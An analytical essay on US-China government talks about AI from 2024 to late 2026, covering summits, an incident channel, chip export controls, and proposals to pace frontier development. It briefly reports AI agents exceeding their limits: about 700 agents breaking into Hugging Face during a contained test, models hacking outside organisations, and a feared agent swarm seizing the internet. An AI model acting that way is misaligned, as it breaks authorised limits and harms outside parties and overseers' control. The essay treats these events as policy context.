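The first official talks on AI took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. China described them as a follow-up to an understanding that Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had reached near San Francisco the previous November. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that the White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side. The Chinese foreign ministry's North America department led the Chinese side, supported by science, industry and internet agencies.

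The American delegation complained about misuse of AI, including by China, while the Chinese delegation objected to American limits on AI chip exports. Both sides called the talks constructive, but they did not issue a joint statement or agree on any project.

In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) blames a mismatch between the delegations at the meeting. The United States sent technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, and China sent foreign-policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted. Geopolitechs adds that China seemed to treat AI much as it had treated climate change, as a subject where cooperation could steady the whole relationship.

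That November, Biden and Xi met at a summit of Pacific economies in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* credits the Geneva talks with producing this agreement. The talks may have helped, but the commitment was also easy to make because it did not require either country to slow its AI development. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) lists AI risks as an area of cooperation, along with drug control, military communication and climate change.

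Official talks then stopped for about a year and a half. Geopolitechs describes the Trump administration, which took office in January 2025, as lukewarm about restarting them, and says negotiations over AI centred on chips.

AI kept improving quickly during the gap, and three leading developers began adding biological safeguards to their new models. None of this restarted the talks, so rapid progress alone is not enough to make the two governments meet.

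### The Beijing summit

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. On the first day of the visit, Singer noted that Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 had found security flaws that experts had missed for decades. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had warned that criminals could use AI to attack American banks on a large scale.

The two countries also had new friction over AI. An article from Fudan University in Shanghai describes a White House memorandum that accused foreign groups, mainly in China, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models.

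At the summit, Trump and Xi agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI. Bessent said in an interview that the two countries would set up a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, such as terrorists and criminal groups. He described Mythos as a sudden improvement and said he expected similar jumps from OpenAI and Google.

The Chinese announcement was much vaguer. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes a foreign ministry spokesperson as saying that the two countries should promote the development of AI and improve its governance. He did not mention non-state actors. Trump told Fox News that he wanted some guardrails but that it was hard to agree on them with a competitor.

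Bessent's remarks are the most direct evidence that new capabilities led the United States to talk. They explain less about China, where some experts had wanted talks before Mythos attracted attention. AI Safety in China notes that Zhao Hai, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, called in January for official talks to resume. In February, Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic risks.

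Bessent said that talks could start within four to eight weeks, or by mid-July at the latest. The next AI discussion that either government made public appears to have taken place on 20 September, during trade talks in New York. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) names Bessent, the US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer and the Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng as the participants. Officials may have been in touch privately before then, but a four-month wait does not suggest great urgency.

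### The September dialogue and the incident channel

Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The two governments announced almost the same AI agreement in different terms. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) calls the new body the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and says the two sides will use it to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House called it the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". The White House also said both sides had agreed to use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", for AI in general, but the Chinese list does not use it.

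The leaders differed in tone too. CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* reports that Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said it must develop under human control. Hindustan Times' *‘Respect, fairness, reciprocity’* reports that Xi also wanted the countries to draw on each other's strengths in AI instead of guarding against each other, which seems closely tied to China's objection to export controls.

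The most practical part of the agreement was a channel for the two governments to tell each other about AI incidents. Neither said what would count as one. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, told VOA, the American state broadcaster, that each country would first need to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other, and would probably need technical staff to handle the messages.

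In July, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during what was meant to be a contained test. Whether such an attack would require a notification depends on the threshold. Triolo suggested that an agent's unauthorised access to a website in either country could be enough, which would cover this attack. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the channel to cover only serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital, a standard the Hugging Face attack probably would not meet.

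A government may also hesitate to report an incident if the report would reveal a weakness in its own systems or the abilities of an unreleased model. Triolo thinks the channel will last only if the two sides can protect such information. The channel may not be working yet. In a speech reported on 11 November by the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), Bessent still spoke of the two countries as establishing it.

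### Chip restrictions and the Shenzhen meeting

On 16 November, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The restrictions also cover data centres in other countries, where Chinese companies can rent computing power without buying restricted chips. The measures came amid a scandal over alleged Chinese espionage that had led Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to resign. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

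Three days later, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, where China was hosting the same annual summit of Pacific economies. Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio, whose departments had helped draft the restrictions, sat beside Trump. In its account of the meeting, China nevertheless promised more cooperation on AI.

The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that he counted this among the main achievements of the trip. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control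 AI In Military Situations* (2026) gives a broader and less specific Chinese version, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control.

If Bessent described the agreement accurately, it goes further than the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. The two governments have not said which military actions count as major or how either could check that the other was complying. A commander who has only seconds to approve a machine's recommendation is involved in the decision but may not have much control over it.

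Trump also said on 20 November that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" on AI. WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026) found no details of what these would be or when negotiations would start. In Shenzhen, he had rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The two statements are compatible if he objects to global rules but not to an agreement with China alone. He would still disagree with Beijing, which wants the United Nations to play the central role in governing AI.

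### The promised November exchange

Before the trip, Bessent said the two sides would advance the new dialogue in Shenzhen, and VOA reported that experts expected the next round at or around the summit. No official statement or news report appears to describe a separate round in November. Officials may have met privately, or the governments may have counted the presidents' meeting as the exchange.

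The similarly named "US-China Political Dialogue", which Beijing hosted on 12 November, was a separate event. Anews' *China, US hold political dialogue as Xi set to host Trump* (2026) describes it as a discussion of the whole relationship. Representatives of American political parties, businesses and think tanks took part, along with Chinese officials and academics.

The November exchange was the first test of whether the dialogue could keep to a schedule without the presidents, and there is no public evidence that it did. The next scheduled meeting is again between the leaders, at the G20 summit near Miami on 14 and 15 December. AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026) reports that Trump told Fox News that Xi would attend. Realitatea's *Trump spune că Putin a refuzat invitația* (2026) lists the summit's main themes as deregulation, energy security and new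 technologies. Reuters expects Trump and Xi to address unfinished tariff cuts there, along with the future of their trade truce, which expires on 10 January. Neither government seems to have announced a session of the AI dialogue.

### Which explanation fits the record

Comparing two summits gives the best evidence that new capabilities mattered. In *Visit Chalks Out Path to More Stability*, a Chinese-sponsored Los Angeles Times supplement, Foreign Minister Wang Yi counts three meetings between Trump and Xi from Trump's return to office until late September 2026. One took place in late 2025, and no AI talks followed. The same two presidents met again in May 2026 and agreed to start AI talks.

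Mythos is the most obvious difference between the two occasions. Bessent cited it, and so did the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a prominent Chinese think tank, in an essay published on 13 May. But relations had also improved since the trade war of 2025, and two meetings are too few to separate the effect of the model from the effect of better relations.

Incidents with AI agents only partly explain the talks. The Hugging Face attack happened two months after the Beijing summit, so it cannot have caused the decision to hold a dialogue. It could have caused the agreement on an incident channel, but that idea predates the attack. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University proposed communication mechanisms for AI incidents on 12 May. Another article from Fudan University cites a Reuters report that Trump's advisers wanted communication channels, including one for AI, before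 the May summit. The attack more likely made both governments more willing to adopt an existing proposal.

The organisation of the talks fits well with the view that they are a product of trade diplomacy. Bessent leads the American side on both trade and AI, and the September discussion in New York was part of trade negotiations. China's list of outcomes from the Washington summit puts the AI dialogue seventh of eight, between drug enforcement and the loan of two pandas. On this view, a dialogue on AI is an easy way for both governments to show that a summit has succeeded.

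A stronger version of the trade explanation is that China discusses safety in the hope of getting chips in return. China promised more cooperation three days after the United States tightened its restrictions, although one might expect it to withdraw if it were hoping for chips. The explanation could still be right. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, thinks Beijing wants to preserve its relationship with Trump so that he will hold back further controls. If she is right, China may have kept talking because of the restrictions. Singer argues that the United States should refuse any trade of chips for safety, as it did in 2024.

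It is also unclear how much China wants the chips it can still buy. Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the most advanced chip available to them under licence, because China is building up its own chip industry. He has an interest in making American controls look harmless. But if he is right, access to the H200 gives Washington little to bargain with, and China's objections are probably about the more advanced chips and the rented computing power.

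The leaders' relationship seems to explain the timing best. Since Lima, every public agreement on AI between the two countries has come out of a meeting between their presidents, and the Geneva talks also followed one. Wang calls such meetings the anchor of the relationship. However, officials often save announcements for summits, so the same pattern would appear whatever had brought the governments together. And when the presidents met in late 2025, they did not start AI talks.

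The most plausible account combines these causes. New capabilities made AI more urgent for Washington in 2026, the summit calendar determined when the governments announced anything, and Beijing joined mainly to stabilise relations and limit the damage from export controls. The record supports this account only weakly, because it consists of five meetings that produced a statement on AI, with a gap of about a year and a half after the second, and because all four causes were present at once by September 2026.

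Statements of motive are also weak evidence. Bessent was speaking to American investors and voters when he explained why the talks mattered, and the Chinese government has said little about its reasons. Even if this record were twice as likely under one explanation as under another, someone who had thought the two explanations equally likely would raise the probability of the first only from 50% to 67%.

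Future events could make the causes easier to tell apart. The capability explanation would be more likely if a frightening new model appeared when no summit was near and officials met within weeks. If the dialogue lapsed as soon as the presidents stopped meeting, even though models were still improving quickly, that explanation would be less likely.

### Biology in the official texts

Biology seems to have had little part in the public agreements. China's announcement in May and its list of outcomes in September do not mention it, and neither do the passages on AI that news organisations quoted from the White House's fact sheet that month.

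Bessent's aim of keeping models from non-state actors could extend to preventing biological attacks, but the danger he described publicly was a cyberattack on banks. Chinese experts, who were not speaking for their government, have been more explicit about biological risks. Xiao named biosecurity as an area where AI could give small groups new means of attack, and the think tank's essay listed biological security among the things that losing control of AI could endanger.

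Officials may have discussed the subject in private, and they have good reason to be careful with details. Singer recommends that the two countries share methods for testing models but not specialised biological knowledge that could increase the risk.

An incident channel is also poorly suited to this danger. A break-in at a website is a single event that a company can detect and report, but a model's help with biology could be spread over many conversations that look like ordinary research, leaving nothing to report until much later. Testing models before release could show earlier whether they can give such help, and Bessent said in his November speech that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for this testing.

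## How slower AI progress would change the pressure for talks

No broad measure of AI capability had levelled off by November 2026, so nobody has yet seen how the United States and China would treat each other during a slowdown. Predictions have to rely on the motives that officials and analysts describe today. Most of them argue that fast progress makes talks urgent. It is reasonable to infer that slower progress would reduce the pressure for talks, but this could be wrong, because governments that begin talking out of alarm may continue for other reasons.

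### A plateau and a deliberate slowdown

If AI progress plateaus because methods or inputs run short, developers in both countries gain less from each new model, whether or not their governments agree to slow down or trust each other. This removes one reason to negotiate. A lasting deliberate slowdown would itself need a difficult negotiation, because either side could refuse it or break it in secret.

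Short slowdowns have happened without any agreement between countries. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic paused training on new models after some of their models hacked outside organisations, then largely resumed after strengthening their safeguards. American restrictions in June also took Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market for weeks.

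A company can survive a pause of a few weeks, but it could lose the lead if it paused for a year. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the resulting problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that both slowed down. Countries face the same problem, and no higher authority can enforce a bargain between them.

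Governments might also struggle to tell why a rival had stopped releasing better models. The rival might have reached a technical limit, be holding back for safety, or be keeping its best models for private use. Each possibility calls for a different response, so governments would still have some need for contact even if progress stalled.

### Proposals to pace development

In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development (reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* on thezvi). They wrote that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. Zvi Mowshowitz stresses that they were asking for preparation, not an immediate slowdown. The signatories did not specify the tools, and Fortune (2026) found the letter's wording careful and slightly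 vague. OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed the letter.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He says a pause made little sense in 2023 because models then were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He now believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He changed his mind because of AI's growing role in building its successors and the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He fears that within six to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

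Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators, such as METR, employee-level access, much as some bank supervisors work inside the banks they oversee. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step without waiting for others. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman as agreeing on the need for pacing.

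*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposed legislation with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Amodei still rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because it might let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. He wants the United States to keep its export controls while coordinating with China on safety.

Beijing reacted badly to this combination. *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), an Associated Press story, quotes foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun saying that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. The state-run Global Times called the September essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States also restricted China's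 access to the most advanced computing power.

Lee's question is about the weakest part of the plan. Amodei is asking China to slow down while it is behind, and to accept controls meant to keep it behind. His company would also benefit if its Chinese competitors had fewer chips. He could still be right about the danger, but China would need some other reason to agree.

The Center for American Progress, a think tank in Washington, argues that an out-of-control AI could threaten the Communist Party's hold on power, and that the Party probably worries more about an American company rushing out a model than about Chinese companies doing so. If so, China would gain from an American slowdown even if it stayed behind. But this is an American guess about Chinese thinking, and Chinese officials have not publicly offered to slow down in return.

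Washington has not offered to pause either. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September that the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause". A few days later, President Trump played down calls to slow development and said that "whoever wins AI, wins." But VOA reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari called in November for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

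The Center for American Progress had proposed five modest results for the September talks:

- a channel for urgent safety concerns
- a definition of a "genuine security threat" that would justify pacing
- a working group with a date for its next meeting
- a joint declaration in favour of publishing research on controlling AI
- a statement by the two presidents on the risk of losing control

The governments agreed to set up an incident channel and to hold another exchange in November. Both steps improve communication without limiting either side's AI development. The governments published no definition of a threat and no commitment to consider pacing.

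### Less fear of a sudden breakthrough

If new capabilities created some of the pressure for talks in 2026, slower progress should reduce that pressure. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (Brookings Institution, 2026), MacCarthy and Schonander call Anthropic's April announcement of Claude Mythos the turning point in the effort to restart talks. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Bessent expects the need for new kinds of risk management to grow as AI advances.

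A plateau would weaken this reason most for dangers that depend on models nobody has built. If AI stopped speeding up its own development, officials would have less cause to worry about a system improving faster than people could understand it. Amodei's first reason for pacing would therefore be much weaker. His second would weaken less, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face already exist and developers would still have to learn to control them.

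Alarm can also make governments more hostile. The 2025 Cairo Review essay *A Costly Illusion of Control* warns that if either country thought the other was close to AGI, it might consider attacking the data centres involved. It adds that Beijing might act against Taiwan, which makes the most advanced AI chips, if it believed American companies were about to succeed. In that case, slower progress would reduce both the pressure to talk and the danger of a crisis, so fewer emergency meetings would be a bad sign only if the danger had stayed the same.

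The talks might also continue out of habit. The timing of the two governments' AI announcements has largely depended on when their leaders meet, and trade disputes would keep the leaders meeting during a plateau. AI could remain on the agenda but receive less attention.

### A smaller prize for winning

Some people expect the first country with AGI to gain a decisive and lasting advantage. On that view, a country risks a great deal by making even a small concession on safety if the concession reduces its chance of being first.

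A simple example shows how this belief affects the decision. Suppose an agreement would lower a country's chance of winning by five percentage points and the chance of a shared disaster by one point. If W is the value that the country puts on winning and C is the cost of the disaster, it gains from the agreement when

0.01 × C > 0.05 × W

The disaster must therefore be more than five times as bad as winning is good. If slower progress halved the value the country placed on winning, a disaster half as bad would be enough to justify the agreement. But slower progress might also make disaster less likely. If the agreement then removed only half a percentage point of risk, the two changes would cancel out, and the country would be no more willing to sign than before.

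The Cairo Review essay argues that belief in a decisive advantage has blocked progress towards international safety rules. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke made a similar argument in The Wire China in 2025, writing that American companies were racing one another towards AGI and using the prospect of a Chinese AGI to argue against regulation. They said that most influential Chinese policy advisers doubted AGI was imminent and saw current methods as promising but probably inadequate, and that China's government cared more about using AI throughout the economy.

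If many Chinese advisers still expect slower progress, it would change beliefs more in Washington than in Beijing. But their expectations may have changed. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University notes that the head of the Chinese developer DeepSeek and a co-founder of another, Z.ai, have recently discussed AGI in public.

The United States and China would also remain rivals without a single goal to reach first. If models stopped improving quickly, the two countries would compete harder to sell them, build them into factories and persuade other countries to adopt them. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) suggests that Washington already worries that China could be first to use AI in industry on a large scale, even if it is not first to build the most powerful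 model. Commercial rivals can agree on safety standards more easily than states that expect one winner, but they have reasons to use those standards against each other's products.

### More time to agree on terms and checks

The Center for American Progress calls time the scarcest resource for AI control, ahead of chips, energy or capital. Slower progress would give negotiators more time before new models made their work obsolete. On an index that rises 15 points a year, models gain five points between meetings held every four months. If growth fell to five points a year, that gain would take a year, and a list of tests or dangerous capabilities would stay useful about three times as long.

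The governments would have to settle a lot before agreeing on limits. Singer, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, notes that both countries' tests for extreme risks are at an early stage and mostly lack common standards. Developers update models after release, so test results can go out of date. The two sides also lack a shared vocabulary. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab has found many Chinese definitions of "loss of control".

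Before the September talks, China's state broadcaster, CCTV, published a post asking the United States to distinguish a genuine security threat from mere technological competition. Analysts widely read the post as a statement of China's conditions. The Center for American Progress thinks this distinction could be the basis for an agreement, and recommends a narrow definition that the two sides could later widen. The distinction is hard to draw because the same capability can matter for both security and competition. For example, a model that finds software flaws helps companies repair them and also helps spies exploit them.

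Checking compliance would be harder still. The CCTV post said that Washington should investigate American companies and submit them to outside audits before asking China to restrict its models. According to the Center for American Progress, much of this has begun, since several American states are investigating OpenAI and Illinois will require independent audits from January 2028. But China's demand for these audits is not an offer to let inspectors into its own companies. Amodei's embedded evaluators would face the same problem, since they could verify an international agreement only if both countries let them in and trusted their reports.

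Connecting AI experts with governments would also take time, according to Xiao. People who understand advanced AI mostly work in companies and universities, while governments have the authority to handle a crisis. She suggests starting with named emergency contacts in the relevant agencies and developing them into a fuller crisis system later. MacCarthy and Schonander also favour starting small, with regular technical exchanges. They would consider red lines and release restrictions only after the two sides have rebuilt some trust.

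Extra time for talks helps only if governments use it. Xiao points out that after the Geneva meeting of May 2024, the two countries went more than two years without another official AI dialogue. Neither government used that time to build a common system of testing. During a plateau, negotiators would have more time but less reason to hurry. A deliberate slowdown could give them both time and a motive to use it, but the governments would need some agreement before it could begin.

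### A smaller American lead

American officials treat their country's lead in AI as a source of bargaining power. According to Fudan University, Bessent said that the United States could discuss AI with China because "we are in the lead", and that this lead was why China was interested in guardrails. In May, Anthropic similarly argued that a large lead by 2028 would help to engage Chinese experts on safety.

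The size of America's AI lead over China depends on the measure. Stanford's 2026 AI Index, cited by Fudan University, put the best American model only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one in March on Arena, a popular benchmark. The same report put private AI investment in the United States at about 23 times China's. In January, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind described leading Chinese models as "only a matter of months behind".

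MacCarthy and Schonander note that nearly all of China's models are open source, so the lag of open-weight models is a rough guide to China's position. To see how an American slowdown could affect that position, suppose that open-weight models are four months behind a frontier that rises 15 points a year on a capability index. They would then trail by five points. By a rule of thumb that Ramez Naam uses, that is about one doubling of the length of task a model can complete reliably.

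Now suppose the leader slows to five points a year. If the followers keep improving at 15 points a year on their own, they gain ten points a year on the leader and catch up in six months. If they rely entirely on copying, they can only reproduce what the leader achieved four months earlier, so they slow down too.

| Months after the leader slows | Gap if followers advance on their own | Gap if followers copy the leader four months later |
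|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 points | 5 points |
| 2 | 3.3 points | 3.3 points |
| 4 | 1.7 points | 1.7 points |
| 6 | None | 1.7 points |
| 12 | Followers lead by 5 points | 1.7 points |

The simple prediction that the gap closes therefore fails if the followers are copying. They would still be four months behind, although four months would represent less progress. The two columns are identical for the first four months, so an American government watching the gap shrink could not tell from the scores alone whether China was about to overtake it.

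The truth is probably between the two columns. Chhabra (2025) testified to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that Chinese companies use distillation to stay "right on our heels" and make up for a shortage of computing power. In September 2026, American security agencies accused Chinese developers of aggressive and malicious distillation. China's commerce ministry called the claims groundless and said that many AI companies use the method. Neither side has shown how quickly Chinese models would improve without stronger models to learn from.

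Whether the United States could slow down alone depends on how much of China's progress comes from copying. In *America First*, mtslive raises the possibility of slowing down alone and points out that the case for coordination depends on the fear that China would otherwise overtake. If Chinese progress came mostly from copying, an American slowdown would also slow China, and the United States would need much less from China in talks. If it came mostly from China's own research, the United States could lose its lead within months by slowing down alone. People who stress how heavily China copies therefore have a weaker case that the United States can't slow down unless China does too.

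In this example, a complete plateau would let even followers who could only copy catch up in four months. But if a shortage of chips or money caused the plateau, the country with more of them might keep its lead, and export controls would become more valuable to Washington and more offensive to Beijing. If the plateau came from a limit in the method, extra chips would bring less improvement, so that country might lose its lead, and export controls would matter less to both governments.

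A smaller lead could help or harm the talks. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations said at a panel covered by VOA that cooperation is harder because China is close enough to believe it can catch up. If he is right, a narrower gap might encourage China to race harder. But equality could also make mutual limits easier to agree on, because neither side would be asking the other to stay behind. Bessent's reasoning suggests that Washington would find it harder to set the terms as its lead shrank, though China might still accept terms that were better for it.

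McGuire favours a wide American lead and also wants safety talks. MacCarthy and Schonander report that he would accept modest limits on American capabilities if the agreement also restricted China's development. They consider that too ambitious and instead want the two countries to exchange information, with neither side's actions depending on concessions by the other. Changes in the lead would affect their proposal less, since a country can explain how it tests models whether it is ahead or behind. But their proposal would also do less to reassure a government that feared being overtaken.

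### Misuse by people outside government

Terrorists and criminals do not need AGI to cause harm, so much of this danger would remain even if general progress slowed. Both governments can also discuss it without accusing each other. Xiao considers misuse by non-state actors the clearest opportunity for early cooperation and suggests starting with cyberattacks and biological misuse. MacCarthy and Schonander include biological weapons on their short list of technical subjects. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations shares their concern about biological risks.

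The two countries have a strong common interest in biosecurity because an outbreak in one could spread to the other. Singer adds that some protections, such as better physical security at biological laboratories, have to be worldwide. An agreement that covered only AI companies would not provide these protections.

Open-weight models are the hardest part of the problem because nobody can recall them. In the example above, they match today's best models within four months whether or not the leader slows down. If today's best models can give dangerous help in biology, slower progress at the frontier would not stop that help from becoming available without safeguards.

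MacCarthy and Schonander warn against using safety talks to press China to restrict open models, since Beijing would see this as an attempt to hold back its industry. They suggest discussing how to make such models safer instead, though they acknowledge that this is an unsolved technical problem. Washington would also have trouble demanding restrictions because, according to the Center for American Progress, the Trump administration has exempted Chinese open-weight models from the secret framework it applies to American models.

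Xi has said that AI must remain under human control and that countries should prevent its malicious use. Some experts thought this might signal future limits on Chinese open models. Until China sets such limits, preventing malicious use, the subject on which the two countries agree most easily, will depend partly on open models, which China's negotiators would prefer not to discuss.

### Which subjects would stay urgent

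Biological uplift and general AI progress can rise or slow independently, so there are four possible situations. The table lists the subjects that would most need official attention in each.

| | Biological uplift rising | Biological uplift flat |
|---|---|---|
| **General progress fast** | Loss of control, cyberattacks and pacing, together with biological testing and open-weight releases | Loss of control, cyberattacks, military use and pacing |
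| **General progress slow** | Biological testing, open-weight releases, screening of DNA orders and laboratory security | Misuse of existing models, military use, incident contacts and common definitions |

In the top row, governments would have to prepare for models they had not yet seen. Rising biological uplift would add to the work, because a test for loss of control reveals little about whether a model can help someone in a laboratory. If uplift stayed flat, officials could concentrate on cyberattacks and on AI systems that act against instructions, though they would still need to test new models to confirm that uplift was flat.

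If general AI progress were slow but biological uplift kept rising, a government that judged urgency by general test scores could relax at the wrong time. Uplift could rise without another major advance towards AGI if people learned to use existing models better, developers connected those models to laboratory robots, or biological design tools improved. The most useful talks would then be about testing for biological misuse and barriers outside AI, and a pause in training larger language models would do little to help.

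If both were slow or flat, some dangers would remain because armies and companies would keep deploying existing systems. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that, without clear limits, commanders could come to rely on AI recommendations under wartime pressure. Xiao worries that one country might mistake an AI failure for a deliberate attack and retaliate. Both problems can arise even if models never improve, and an incident channel could help with the second.

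Talks might also turn to easier subjects. Xiao suggests protecting children, retraining workers and adapting education, which she regards as the least politically sensitive. Cooperation on these could keep officials in contact through a slowdown, so they would already know whom to call if progress sped up again.
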